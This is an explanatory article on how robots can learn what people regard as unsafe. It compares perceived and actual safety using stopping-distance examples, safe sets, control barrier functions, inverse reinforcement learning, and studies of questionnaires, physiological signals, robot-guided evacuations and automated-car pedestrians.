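# How Robots Learn What People Regard as Unsafe

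## What it means for a robot to be safe, and to seem safe

Research on perceived safety in robotics studies how a robot can learn which situations people believe are dangerous, and how it should then change its motion. The robots include factory arms, drones, household machines and self-driving cars. The people may be close to the robot or supervising it from a distance.

The problem is fairly new because factories used to avoid it by putting the robot behind a barrier or shutting it off when somebody came near. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation, points out that neither remedy works for a robot designed to work among people. Such a robot has to avoid hurting people and also take into account what they think is about to hurt them. People can fear harmless motions, and they can stand calmly in front of machines that cannot stop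 in time. The hard question of the field is whether the robot should then act on the person's judgment or on the physical danger. A designer answers it, knowingly or not, as soon as the robot starts to learn from people.

### Three senses of "safe"

A robot is actually safe if it can still physically avoid doing harm from its current state, given its real brakes and surroundings. Someone must first decide what counts as harm. One definition, which *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work, allows nothing worse than mild contusions.

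*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC wrote for their own drafting committees, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, based on the current values of society. The engineering definition therefore depends on a social judgement. The guide also warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", and recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

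The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard's 2011 edition did not deal with people and robots sharing a workspace. A separate technical specification added limits on force, pressure and speed for this in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporated most of it. The rule for how far a robot must stay from a person is now in a binding annex of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). That document covers workplaces that the public cannot enter, with working adults as operators, and excludes household, medical and public service robots. It also avoids the phrase "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. The same kind of application can have very different risks depending on whether the arm handles a hot metal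 bolt or a box of paper tissues.

Perceived safety is a person's own judgement or feeling of whether the robot's behaviour is safe. Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on it and found no settled vocabulary. Some researchers use "psychological", "mental" or "subjective" safety to mean the same thing. Others study trust or comfort, which overlap with it, or the stress, fear, anxiety and surprise that show its absence. Rubagotti and colleagues adopt a definition for robotics that combines the danger a user perceives with the comfort the user feels. These don't always match, since someone may know that a robot arm will stop and flinch anyway. Only the judgement of danger can be true or false, but the stress behind a flinch can damage health if it goes on for long enough.

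In *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, Linard uses a sensor that prevents collisions to distinguish three kinds of safety. Adding the sensor is an example of normative safety, an attempt to reduce risk by following good practice. Objective safety is measured by counting accidents with and without the sensor. Perceived safety depends on whether people believe in the system, which they are more likely to do if it raises no unnecessary alarms and passes simple tests. Linard's objective safety is a record over many journeys, so it differs slightly from actual safety, which is a property of one robot at one moment. A good record is evidence that a robot usually avoids accidents, but it doesn't show whether a particular robot has room to stop at a given moment.

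### A robot that needs one metre to stop

A robot is moving at 2 m/s straight towards a person who is standing still. It can brake at 2 m/s², reacts instantly and cannot swerve. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, v²/2a, which is 4/4, or 1 metre. The robot can still stop in time if it is more than a metre from the person, but if it is any closer it will hit them whatever it does.

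Suppose the person watching believes the robot brakes at only 1 m/s². By the same formula, they want a distance of 2 metres. Between 1 and 2 metres, they judge the robot unsafe although it is safe, which is unfounded alarm. Another person believes it brakes at 4 m/s² and is content with half a metre. Between 0.5 and 1 metre, that person judges the robot safe although it is not, which is unfounded confidence. If the robot began braking only at half a metre, it would still be moving at 1.4 m/s when it reached them.

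Both observers see the distance and speed correctly, want to avoid a collision, and reason properly from what they believe, but they are wrong about one number. People may also disagree about what counts as failure (one wants no contact, another wants half a metre of personal space), though the example shows that they can have very different ideas of danger even when they agree on that.

The standard's calculation, called speed and separation monitoring, gives another distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the required separation as the sum of the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops, the distance the robot covers while it reacts, its braking distance, and margins for intrusion into the sensed area and for errors in locating the human and the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*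 (2026) calculates a separation of 1.90 metres for a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, margins of 0.33 metres and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. For the example's robot, at 2 m/s, the same assumptions give 1.92 + 0.40 + 1.00 + 0.33, or 3.65 metres.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance. The figure of 1 metre held only because the person stood still. If they had been approaching at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have needed 2.6 metres even with an instant reaction and perfect sensors, and the 2 metres the observer wanted would have been too little. Actual safety therefore always depends on assumptions about what the surroundings may do. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call such a set of assumptions the operational design domain, a term from the car industry,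 and treat every guarantee as a guarantee within one.

Engineers can also be wrong about their own robot. Load, temperature, wear, the state of the floor and dirt on the sensors all shift the real stopping distance. In the worked case, a measured separation of 2.0 metres looks sufficient by 10 centimetres on the nominal figures, but under the conditions of the day, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* calculates, it falls about 0.86 metres short. An operator who had been muttering that the thing was too close would have been right. A gap between a worker's judgement and an engineer's calculation does not show by itself which of them has made the mistake. (In the braking example the true deceleration is simply given, and the person stands still. Real robots offer no such convenience.)

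### Keep-out sets, safe sets and filters

Control engineers distinguish two sets of states that people conflate in ordinary speech. The keep-out set contains the states that count as failure, which here means any contact with the person. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can still avoid the keep-out set forever. Many states are in neither set. Hsu and colleagues note that a drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away is already unsafe, even though it has not crashed yet. The robot in the example is also already unsafe at 0.8 metres.

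Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes the largest safe set. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but less useful. For example, a robot that stays parked is in one. The method starts from the signed distance to the keep-out set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside. For each state, it computes a value V, which is the smallest signed distance that will occur from then on if the robot does the best it can to keep away. Where wind or modelling errors matter, the calculation assumes the worst-case disturbance. The largest safe set contains every state where V is zero or more.

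In the example, the best control is full braking, so V is the current distance minus the stopping distance: V = d − v²/(2a). Each observer in effect computes the same function with their own value of a. The results below are in metres, for a speed of 2 m/s.

| Distance to the person | V with the real brakes (2 m/s²) | V for someone who believes 1 m/s² | V for someone who believes 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
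| 2.5 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 m | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.1 |

The values in all three columns have the same sign in the first and last rows. At 1.5 metres the true value is positive but the cautious observer's is negative, and at 0.8 metres the true value is negative but the trusting observer's is positive.

A safety filter is a controller that uses V to override the robot only when it is about to leave a safe set. In the simplest version, which Scobee describes, the robot follows commands from its task planner or human operator while V is above zero, and takes the best avoiding action when V reaches zero. This is useful because some people can program the task while others build the filter, without either group having to consider the other's work.

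The computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot, and according to Hsu and colleagues it becomes impractical beyond about six. Designers of bigger systems compute a smaller safe set instead, and a filter built on that will sometimes intervene when the robot was safe. A filter built on the largest safe set can also look unsafe. In the example, it lets the robot approach a person at full speed until exactly 1 metre remains, then applies maximum braking. Because it is as permissive as a safe filter can be, it lets the robot move through the whole range of distances at which people feel alarmed but are not in danger. Near the boundary, the motion can also be jerky, as the task planner keeps commanding the robot forward and the filter keeps overriding it.

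### Braking early

Control barrier functions give a smoother filter. The idea goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Describe the safe set by a function h that is zero or more inside it and zero on its edge; then a system that starts inside will stay inside exactly when h does not fall at the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace what happened next. Several later methods applied the rule everywhere, so that h could never fall at all. That is safe but much too strict, because a robot that obeys it can never come any closer to danger than it already is. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as the edge approaches. In its simplest form it reads

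dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer picks. At each moment the filter looks for the command that satisfies this inequality and differs least from the one the task planner wanted. If noise or a modelling error knocks the system just outside the safe set, the same condition drives it back.

In the example, γ determines how early the robot brakes. Let h be the value function from before, d − v²/2a. While the robot coasts at 2 m/s, d and h both shrink by 2 metres every second. The condition allows this as long as 2 is no more than γh, so the robot may coast until h has fallen to 2/γ. Adding the 1 metre of stopping distance, we find that braking begins at d = 1 + 2/γ metres. This is 1.5 metres when γ is 4 per second, 2 metres when γ is 2, and 3 metres when γ is 1. As γ grows, the braking point approaches 1 metre and the filter behaves more like the abrupt one in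 the previous section.

All of these robots are equally safe, but they would not look equally safe. At γ = 1, the robot slows so early that even an observer who believes its brakes are weak sees it stay outside their own limit the whole time it is slowing. At γ = 2, it begins to slow at 2 metres, where that observer would want braking to start, but it slows more gently than they would like, so they would still be somewhat alarmed. A low γ can therefore reassure observers, but the robot takes longer. This is a crude method because γ does not represent what anyone believes.

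In practice, engineers tune γ for purposes other than reducing people's unease. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) based a barrier function on the industrial separation rule. It takes the smallest distance they predict between human and robot during a worst-case stop and subtracts a fixed 0.25 metres. They also report that a larger γ lets the arm come closer before the filter acts, while a smaller one makes it brake earlier. They chose their controller settings, including a γ of 9.65, with an automatic search that rewarded speed along the path and penalised tracking errors and safety violations, but did not consider whether people felt uneasy.

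In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a conventional controller that slows the arm according to the instantaneous separation completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while the plain barrier filter completed 994. But with that filter, the arm strayed far from the planned path as it dodged. A second version, which could also slow the task down and had to keep the arm within a tube around the path, had a mean path error 63 per cent lower than the first. Parma and colleagues wanted the arm to stay near its path because a stray arm may hit fixed equipment and may confuse the operator. The second reason concerns perceived safety, while the rest of the paper is about actual and certified safety.

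### Constraints and costs

A barrier condition is a constraint, which forbids certain states or actions, whereas a penalty only discourages them. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 point to each second of delay and 100 points to a collision. It will wait 90 seconds for somebody to move out of the way, but it will hit them rather than wait 110. A larger collision penalty makes the planner wait longer, but with any finite penalty, a long enough delay will still lead it to choose the collision. A constraint rules out the collision however long the delay. Scobee's main argument for learning constraints from people as well as rewards is that a reward can describe behaviour that people discourage, but not behaviour that must not occur.

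Constraints can cause problems too. The early literature on robots in crowds uses the term "freezing robot" for one that stays still because it can't find a motion it can prove safe. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the exit ramp instead. A designer must also decide what the robot does when no action is permitted. Parma and colleagues have their arm brake as hard as its motors allow. A constraint doesn't have to be absolute; it can limit the probability of ever entering the keep-out set to some small figure, which is closer to the standards bodies' idea of tolerable risk. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are much warier of it for cars, where the rare events it allows are those that kill people.

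A designer can treat a person's sense of danger as one part of a robot's performance or as a hard constraint. Hsu and colleagues list user comfort as part of performance, alongside completion time and energy use, so in their scheme a robot may trade comfort for either of the others. Linard leaves open whether perceived safety should enter the reward or act as a shield, another word for a safety filter. The choice matters more when the person's belief is false. A hard constraint built on the cautious observer's belief makes the example's robot keep an extra metre of clearance, which is annoying but may be worth it. If a designer let the trusting observer's belief replace the physical limit, the robot would hit that observer.

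### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

People rarely state their limits as distances, so a robot has to infer them, and the usual starting point is inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward, which is a score for how well things are going. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The reward is commonly a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance to people and progress towards the goal, and the algorithm tries to find the weights.

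People are inconsistent, so the method needs a model of imperfect behaviour. The standard one treats a person as noisily rational. The probability that they produce a trajectory ξ (a whole sequence of states and actions) rises exponentially with its reward R:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. Say that driving past a pedestrian at 2 metres has a reward of −1 and passing at 1.2 metres has a reward of −3. The wider path is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Small lapses are common under this model and expensive ones are rare. The scale of the reward sets the amount of noise: multiply every reward by ten and the person becomes almost perfectly consistent, shrink them all towards zero and the choices become random. Scobee presents the exponential form as the distribution that reproduces the features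 of the observed behaviour, on average, while assuming as little else as possible. To learn, the algorithm picks the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

The model has a well-known ambiguity: many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward that is zero everywhere, for example, makes every action optimal and so is consistent with anything. A worse ambiguity for safety is that a preference and a false belief can produce the same behaviour. A driver who always starts to brake 2 metres from a pedestrian, at a speed where 1 metre would do, may dislike being close to people, follow a rule about distance, or believe that the brakes are weak. The noise in the model accounts for haphazard slips, but not for a false belief about braking, which pushes every choice the same way. Unless the researcher explicitly adds beliefs to the model, as the work on supervisor safe sets does,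 the algorithm will treat the false belief as a preference.

Human signals come in several kinds. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task acceptably. In an intervention, a supervisor interrupts or corrects a robot that is running on its own. An intervention is needless if the robot would have avoided the danger by itself. A stop signal only ends the run and marks when the person judged it unsafe. People can also rate a robot's motion, say which of two motions they prefer, or remark that the robot is getting too close. Linard separates explicit measures, such as questionnaires and interviews, from implicit ones, such as reaction times and the distance people keep from a robot. Linard also cautions that what people say in surveys doesn't always match what they do.

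These signals arrive at different times and take different amounts of effort to collect. A robot can learn a limit from an intervention only once the person already thinks things are going badly, which is one reason Scobee also turned to demonstrations, where nothing has gone wrong. In the braking example, though, all the signals give the same limit. The cautious observer brakes at 2 metres when driving, hits the stop button at 2 metres when supervising, and gives a poor rating to any run in which the robot is still at full speed inside that distance. All three responses reflect a belief that the robot brakes at 1 m/s². The trusting observer does nothing when the robot is at 0.8 metres, just as they would if it were 3 metres away, so someone has to measure the brakes to tell the two cases apart.

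## How people's sense of safety is measured, and how it departs from actual safety

In the braking example, each observer's sense of safety depended on a single number, the deceleration they believed the robot had. Researchers can't read such a number directly from a real person, so they ask people how safe they feel, record their bodily reactions, observe how far away they stay, or give them a handheld device to report with. Rubagotti and colleagues, who group the studies in their survey by these methods, think the methods work best together. Many researchers used only a questionnaire, probably because it costs so little. A robot that learns from one of these measures will also learn its errors. Only part of what each measure captures is a judgement about danger, and that judgement could be wrong.

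### Questionnaires

A common starting point is Godspeed, a set of five questionnaires about robots that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. In the one on perceived safety, people who have just met a robot rate themselves on five-point scales from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Bartneck and colleagues wanted to measure both danger and comfort, but these scales measure only emotion. They can't distinguish people who are calm because they have checked the robot's brakes from people who are calm because they haven't been paying attention.

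*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire meant to measure more than emotion. It defines perceived danger as the expectation that an encounter, real or imagined, will have harmful consequences. The researchers showed each of 340 people one of four videos and had them answer 22 questions as if they were the person in it. In one video, a four-legged robot rounds a corner and walks towards an oncoming person; in another, a huge robot arm flips a seated person upside down and throws them out of the chair. The answers fell into four groups, which were emotion ("How nervous would you feel?"), physical vulnerability ("How likely was the robot to cause pain?"), ominousness (how menacing the robot was) and alertness (how vigilant the viewer would be). The researchers kept the three strongest questions from each group and confirmed the four-group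 structure with 159 new people and four new videos.

Only the questions about physical vulnerability have answers an engineer could check, because how badly a robot might injure someone depends on its mass, speed and shape, not on how anyone feels about it. But people answer the physical and emotional questions in much the same way. The two groups correlated at 0.81 in the first sample, and the best-fitting model had one overall sense of danger underlying all 12 questions. People who say they would be nervous also tend to say they would be likely to get hurt, though the correlation can't show which came first. People with a general dislike of being around robots also tended to perceive more danger, with a correlation of 0.38 in the first sample and 0.55 in the second. In further experiments, Molan and colleagues found that their scale predicted people's responses better than Godspeed did,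 and that its scores changed when a real robot's speed changed.

People usually fill in a questionnaire after the robot has finished, so they have to sum up several minutes from memory in one answer. In *Evaluation of Human Perceived Safety during HRC Task*, Sahin and Savur compared this with collecting ratings during the task. Twenty students assembled parts brought by a Sawyer robot arm, up to 24 in a trial. They rated how safe they felt from 0 to 1 on a tablet after each part, then gave an overall rating at the end. The average of the ratings after each part correlated with the overall rating at 0.69, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

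The two methods also led to different conclusions about the robot. When only its speed increased, the students rated it significantly less safe afterwards (p = 0.001) but not while they were working with it (p = 0.415). A jerkier path produced the same pattern. When the path was already jerky, however, extra speed significantly lowered the ratings given during the work, while the drop in the overall ratings afterwards was not quite significant. Sahin and Savur partly attribute these differences to the small amount of data from the final questionnaires. People may also judge a fast robot afterwards by their opinion of fast robots in general, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

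### Bodily signals, distance and handheld devices

Bodily signals have an advantage over questionnaires because people can't adjust them to please the experimenter. The usual ones are heart rate, breathing, gaze, the activity of the frowning muscle above the eyebrow, and galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's conductance as people sweat. These signals show how strongly someone is reacting (arousal) more reliably than whether the reaction is pleasant (valence). Kulić and Croft, whose work Rubagotti and colleagues describe, recorded several of them while people sat near a moving industrial arm. With one set of rules for everybody, they could estimate arousal but not valence. The frowning muscle shows displeasure when people look at unpleasant pictures, but it didn't help when the stimulus was a moving robot. Models built for each person did better. Whether the person was attending to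 the robot also mattered, since something else in the room could be causing the reaction.

Movement distorts some of these signals. Skin response changes faster than heart rate, but muscle contraction affects it, so it is hard to use when someone is lifting and carrying things with the robot. This may be why most of the physiological studies in the survey involve industrial arms, often with seated participants.

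Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, tested whether a computer could work out people's ratings from their bodies. They had 27 people play a quiz with a humanoid robot while wearing a wristband that recorded skin conductance and heartbeat, and filmed their faces. The signals from 11 people were too poor to use. For the rest, the better of two classifiers was right 79 per cent of the time about whether the wearer's safety rating was above or below that person's own average. From facial expressions, the best result was 57 per cent, not much better than tossing a coin. (The camera filmed from a corner of the room, which can't have helped.)

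Even the 79 per cent figure should be read with caution. Each rating covered three or four minutes of play, so every moment in that stretch got the same label, regardless of how the person felt at the time. Akalin and colleagues tested the classifier on a held-back quarter of the observations, which is easier than testing it on people who were not in the training data. And because they compared each person with their own average, the classifier could detect that someone felt less safe than usual but not whether they felt safe.

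Distance is easier to record than any of this. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones: intimate up to 0.46 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.7, and public beyond that. Researchers who use his scheme treat keeping a larger distance from a robot as a sign that a person feels less safe. This only works if the person is free to move. In a study by Akalin and colleagues, participants had to stay seated, and one said she felt trapped when the robot came closer.

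People's ratings of a robot's safety can also fail to match the distance they keep from it. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot, people who had met the robot in person rated it slightly less safe on average (3.3) than people who knew it only from videos (3.5). Yet previous experience had no detectable relation to how much room people left when they met the robot head-on. A robot that learned only from that distance would treat the two groups alike.

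Handheld devices record people's feelings as they happen. Zoghbi and colleagues adapted a joystick so that people could report both how strong and how pleasant their feelings were, and Koay and colleagues built a device for reporting comfort on a continuous scale. In studies of automated driving, pedestrians hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. The button shows when somebody changed their mind, but it reduces their feelings to yes or no. Each press or release also lags by the person's reaction time, which matters a good deal when a robot learns from it. Handheld devices also take up a hand and some attention, and few researchers in the survey used one.

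### What makes people feel safe

Around industrial arms, people feel safer when the robot is slow and far away. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, they also accept higher speeds when there is more distance, which is roughly consistent with the physics of avoiding a collision. They prefer smooth, predictable motion, gentle handovers and smaller robots. Previous experience of the task and an explanation of the robot's safety features also help them feel safer. Slowing the arm makes a collision easier to avoid, but explaining its safety features only changes what the person knows about the arm.

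People don't always trust a slower robot more. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 adults load boxes onto a warehouse robot in virtual reality. They varied the robot's speed (0.5, 1 or 1.5 m/s), its height (three levels) and its path (straight or curved). On the curved path, people trusted the robot more at 1 m/s than at either of the other speeds. Participants also rated their fear from 1 to 6. At 1.5 m/s, fear averaged 1.29 on the curved path and 1.05 on the straight one, while at lower speeds the path made no significant difference. Height had no effect on fear, although the tallest robot made the work feel more demanding. All the fear ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, perhaps because participants knew that a projected robot couldn't hurt them.

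Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues give the fullest list of causes of perceived safety in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (2023). The six they name are the context in which people use the robot, comfort, experience and familiarity, trust, a sense of control, and actions that are predictable and transparent. They call actions predictable when a person can tell what the robot will do next, and transparent when the person understands what it is doing now and why. They don't claim to know how the six affect each other. Some of their examples have little to do with speed or distance. People who led a robot on a leash felt less safe and less in control when it followed them than when it went in front. People sharing a floor with an automated forklift felt safer when it projected its intended path onto the ground.

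Akalin and colleagues had earlier tested several of these factors in their quiz experiment with Pepper, a 1.2-metre-tall robot with a friendly face. After an ordinary round of questions, Pepper behaved badly in four ways, and participants filled in questionnaires after each round. The safety ratings below are averages out of 5.

| What Pepper did | Safety rating |
|---|---|
| Ran the quiz normally | 3.70 |
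| Gave grudging or dismissive replies to every answer | 3.34 |
| Made unexpected movements | 3.54 |
| Came within 0.6 m and demanded the answers to sums every 1.5 seconds | 2.97 |
| Stopped responding to speech and marked right answers wrong | 2.90 |

The demands and the speech failure both lowered the rating significantly compared with the normal quiz, but the unexpected movements did not. In that condition, Pepper announced an error, went to sleep for 30 seconds, woke up, drove towards the participant with an alarming sound until it was about 0.6 metres away, and opened and closed its hands twice. People rated this as safer than a robot that couldn't hear them properly, so they can hardly have been rating the chance of bodily harm. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people forgive brief faults that don't interfere with the task, and warn that the result may not hold when unpredictable behaviour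 affects the task.

Across the rounds, people's safety ratings correlated with their comfort (0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). Overlapping questions partly explain these correlations, since four of the eight items in the safety questionnaire asked how comfortable, in control, familiar and reliable things seemed, and separate questionnaires covered comfort, control and trust. The experimental changes are better evidence because Akalin and colleagues chose what Pepper did, but the normal quiz always came first, when participants may have been more inclined to think well of the robot.

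The evidence that predictability makes people feel safer is mixed. Many of the studies of industrial arms support it, and the warehouse participants were more surprised by a fast robot on a curved path, but Pepper's odd movements had little effect. The evidence for control is stronger. In another study from the survey, Pollak and colleagues found that people working with a robot arm were more stressed and had higher heart rates when the arm started every step by itself than when they started each step themselves.

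People also differ in how safe they feel. In the quiz experiment, those who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56). Men gave an average rating of 3.67 and women 3.06. But Rubagotti and colleagues review a study of an industrial arm in which gender made no difference. Koert and colleagues had 25 people try an arm that changed its timing to avoid them. One group perceived this method as safe and another perceived it as unsafe, so no single setting would have suited both.

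### Following a robot that has just failed

A mock fire provided striking evidence of unfounded confidence in robots. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the experiment, which Robinette, Li and colleagues presented in 2016. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, where they would answer a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

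The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was lit up red and pointing towards the back of the building. They had come in from another direction, along a route marked with exit signs. Robinette told WUSF (2016) that the back exit had no sign and the volunteers had not known about it.

Of 42 people, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for more instructions and 3 left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Georgia Tech's account quotes Robinette as saying that all of the volunteers followed, which can't be true of all 42. It is true of the 26 in the main experiment, even though half of them had just watched the robot get lost. The other 16 took part in smaller trials with different failures, and by subtraction 11 of them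 followed the robot. Some followed even when it directed them to a dark room with furniture in the way.

These people relied on a robot for directions after seeing it get directions wrong. That doesn't quite prove that they misjudged the danger. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in through, so they had some reason to look for another way out. They had also spent the visit following the robot's instructions, in a university building where few volunteers would expect a fire to put them in real danger. The researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier computer simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot after it made mistakes. So the smoke either changed people's judgement or made them act without using it.

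Later work supports part of the finding. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment with 112 people, in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The paper reports that 95.28 per cent followed, a figure that probably leaves out a few people, since no whole number out of 112 gives that percentage but 101 out of 106 does. The experiment compared individuals with groups and two approaches to designing the robot, so it is good evidence that people will follow a robot out of a building, but weaker evidence that they will follow one that has just failed.

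According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or make it clear when they are malfunctioning. Since no robot works perfectly, all of them would need to make their malfunctions clear. Treating a lack of complaints as approval is also a problem, because a robot that did so in the mock fire would have counted 37 people as satisfied with its choice of exit.

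### Crossing in front of automated cars

Automated driving should allow a more exact comparison between felt and actual risk, because it is fairly easy to calculate when a car can stop. Several researchers have recorded how safe pedestrians feel. Akalin and colleagues' taxonomy reviews experiments that used buttons to record when pedestrians felt safe to cross. Pedestrians felt safe for longer when the car had an external display showing what it was about to do. Habibovic and colleagues also found that pedestrians felt significantly safer with such a display. The pedestrians in their experiment believed the car was automated, but a hidden person was driving it.

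A car's display for pedestrians doesn't affect its braking, but it can give them better grounds for confidence if it truthfully shows that the car is about to give way. The same signal would mislead them if the car wasn't going to stop. Holländer and colleagues tested malfunctioning displays and found that wrong information lowered people's perceived safety and trust, but that trust quickly recovered. That recovered trust is justified only if someone has repaired the display.

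To find out when pedestrians are mistaken, a researcher needs the car's speed and distance at each moment as well as the button data. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. A pedestrian who lets go of the button when the car is 15 metres away feels unsafe although the car could still stop. One who is still pressing it at 8 metres feels safe although the car could not stop in time. This calculation assumes that the car will brake if somebody steps out, because actual safety, in the sense of a safe set, depends on what the car could do. The first pedestrian has to guess whether it will brake, and may reasonably worry that it won't, even if they believe it could stop in time.

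Passengers can report their feelings in the same way. Rossner and colleagues gave people a handset to use while they rode in a simulated automated car. Researchers could then compare these reports, second by second, with the car's safe set. The reports are less useful without that comparison, because they show when passengers were worried but not whether they had reason to be.

### Alarm at robots that keep their distance

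People can also be afraid of a robot that is not going to hit them. Akalin and colleagues give the example of someone working next to a fast robot with a sharp tool, who would feel constant stress even if the system could prevent any injury. They also cite experiments by Lasota and Shah, in which people felt safer and more comfortable with a robot arm that planned its motion around them than with a standard arm that also prevented collisions.

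The work of Arai and colleagues, which Rubagotti and colleagues summarise, makes it possible to estimate the size of the gap. Arai's team moved an industrial arm near people, measured their skin response and asked about fear, surprise, tiredness and discomfort. They concluded that to avoid mental strain the arm should stay at least 2 metres away and never move faster than 0.5 m/s. The industrial separation rule allows less room. With the assumptions behind the earlier figure of 1.90 metres, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 1.21 metres:

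0.72 (the person's movement) + 0.10 (the robot's reaction) + 0.06 (its braking) + 0.33 (margins) = 1.21 m

Between 1.2 and 2 metres, the arm could satisfy the rule and still cause strain. One figure comes from an experiment and the other from a calculation for a different robot, so the exact width of the gap means little. Strain also doesn't always mean that a person has misjudged the danger. But a designer who adopts 2 metres as the minimum distance rules out any task in which the robot hands something over.

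Arai's team also found that warning people before the robot moved significantly reduced their strain. Like the forklift's projected path, a warning gives people a better idea of what is coming but leaves the physical risk much the same. Kulić and Croft instead changed the robot's motion, comparing a planner that only avoided obstacles with one that also reduced the potential force of a collision. People felt less anxious and surprised with the second planner, especially at high speeds, so actual and perceived safety improved together.

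People don't always fear a robot that meets a safety limit. Maurtua and colleagues demonstrated two protective systems for a robot arm to a wide range of people. One used cameras to stop the arm when somebody came near, and the other limited the arm's power and force. Most people perceived both as safe. Whether a particular robot causes unfounded alarm in particular people therefore needs testing. Besides being uncomfortable, such alarm may lead a supervisor to intervene needlessly.

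### A safety index with a personal exponent

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to combine the physical and personal sides of safety in one number. They simulated a medical evacuation in which a wheeled robot drove up to a casualty and carried them to an ambulance. They recruited 61 people with an average age of 20 at the University of Georgia. Thirty-one played casualties and rode on the robot, and 30 stood as bystanders between the pickup point and the ambulance.

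The robot travelled an 11-metre route in three modes. In two of them it drove itself, at 0.3 m/s in one and 0.75 m/s in the other. In the third, someone secretly steered it by remote control at 0.5 m/s. Each participant experienced every mode twice, in random order. After each of the six runs, they filled in a questionnaire about their emotions, their overall sense of safety, how safe they had felt at different stages of the run, and whether they trusted the robot to do its job.

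The safety index is:

index = [(d − v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

In the formula, d is the distance between robot and person, v is the speed at which they approach each other, and A is the robot's maximum braking. D_min is 0.46 metres, the edge of Hall's intimate zone, and D_max is 3.7 metres, where public space begins. The index runs from 0 (danger) to 1 (safety), and any result outside that range is set to the nearer limit. Apart from the exponent ρ (rho), the index is the value V from the braking example, rescaled and with a keep-out distance of 0.46 metres.

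The exponent, ρ, varies from person to person. The fraction in the brackets lies between 0 and 1, so a smaller exponent makes the index larger. A robot 2 metres away and approaching at 0.75 m/s has a stopping distance of 0.28 metres, assuming it can brake at 1 m/s². Subtracting this and the 0.46 metres from the 2 metres leaves 1.26 metres out of a possible 3.24, or 0.39. For this same position and speed, the index is 0.76 when ρ is 0.29 and 0.40 when ρ is 0.97.

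Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. They assumed that people's ratings scatter around the index with normally distributed errors, so the best ρ minimises the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and the index. For casualties, they used ratings of the robot's approach to pick them up, and for bystanders, ratings of its drive towards where they stood. Each person had a single value of ρ across all three modes.

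| | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety rating (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Safety rating by stage of the run (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| Average ρ | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Average index | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Stage rating, first and second trials | 4.29, 4.30 | 3.58, 4.11 |
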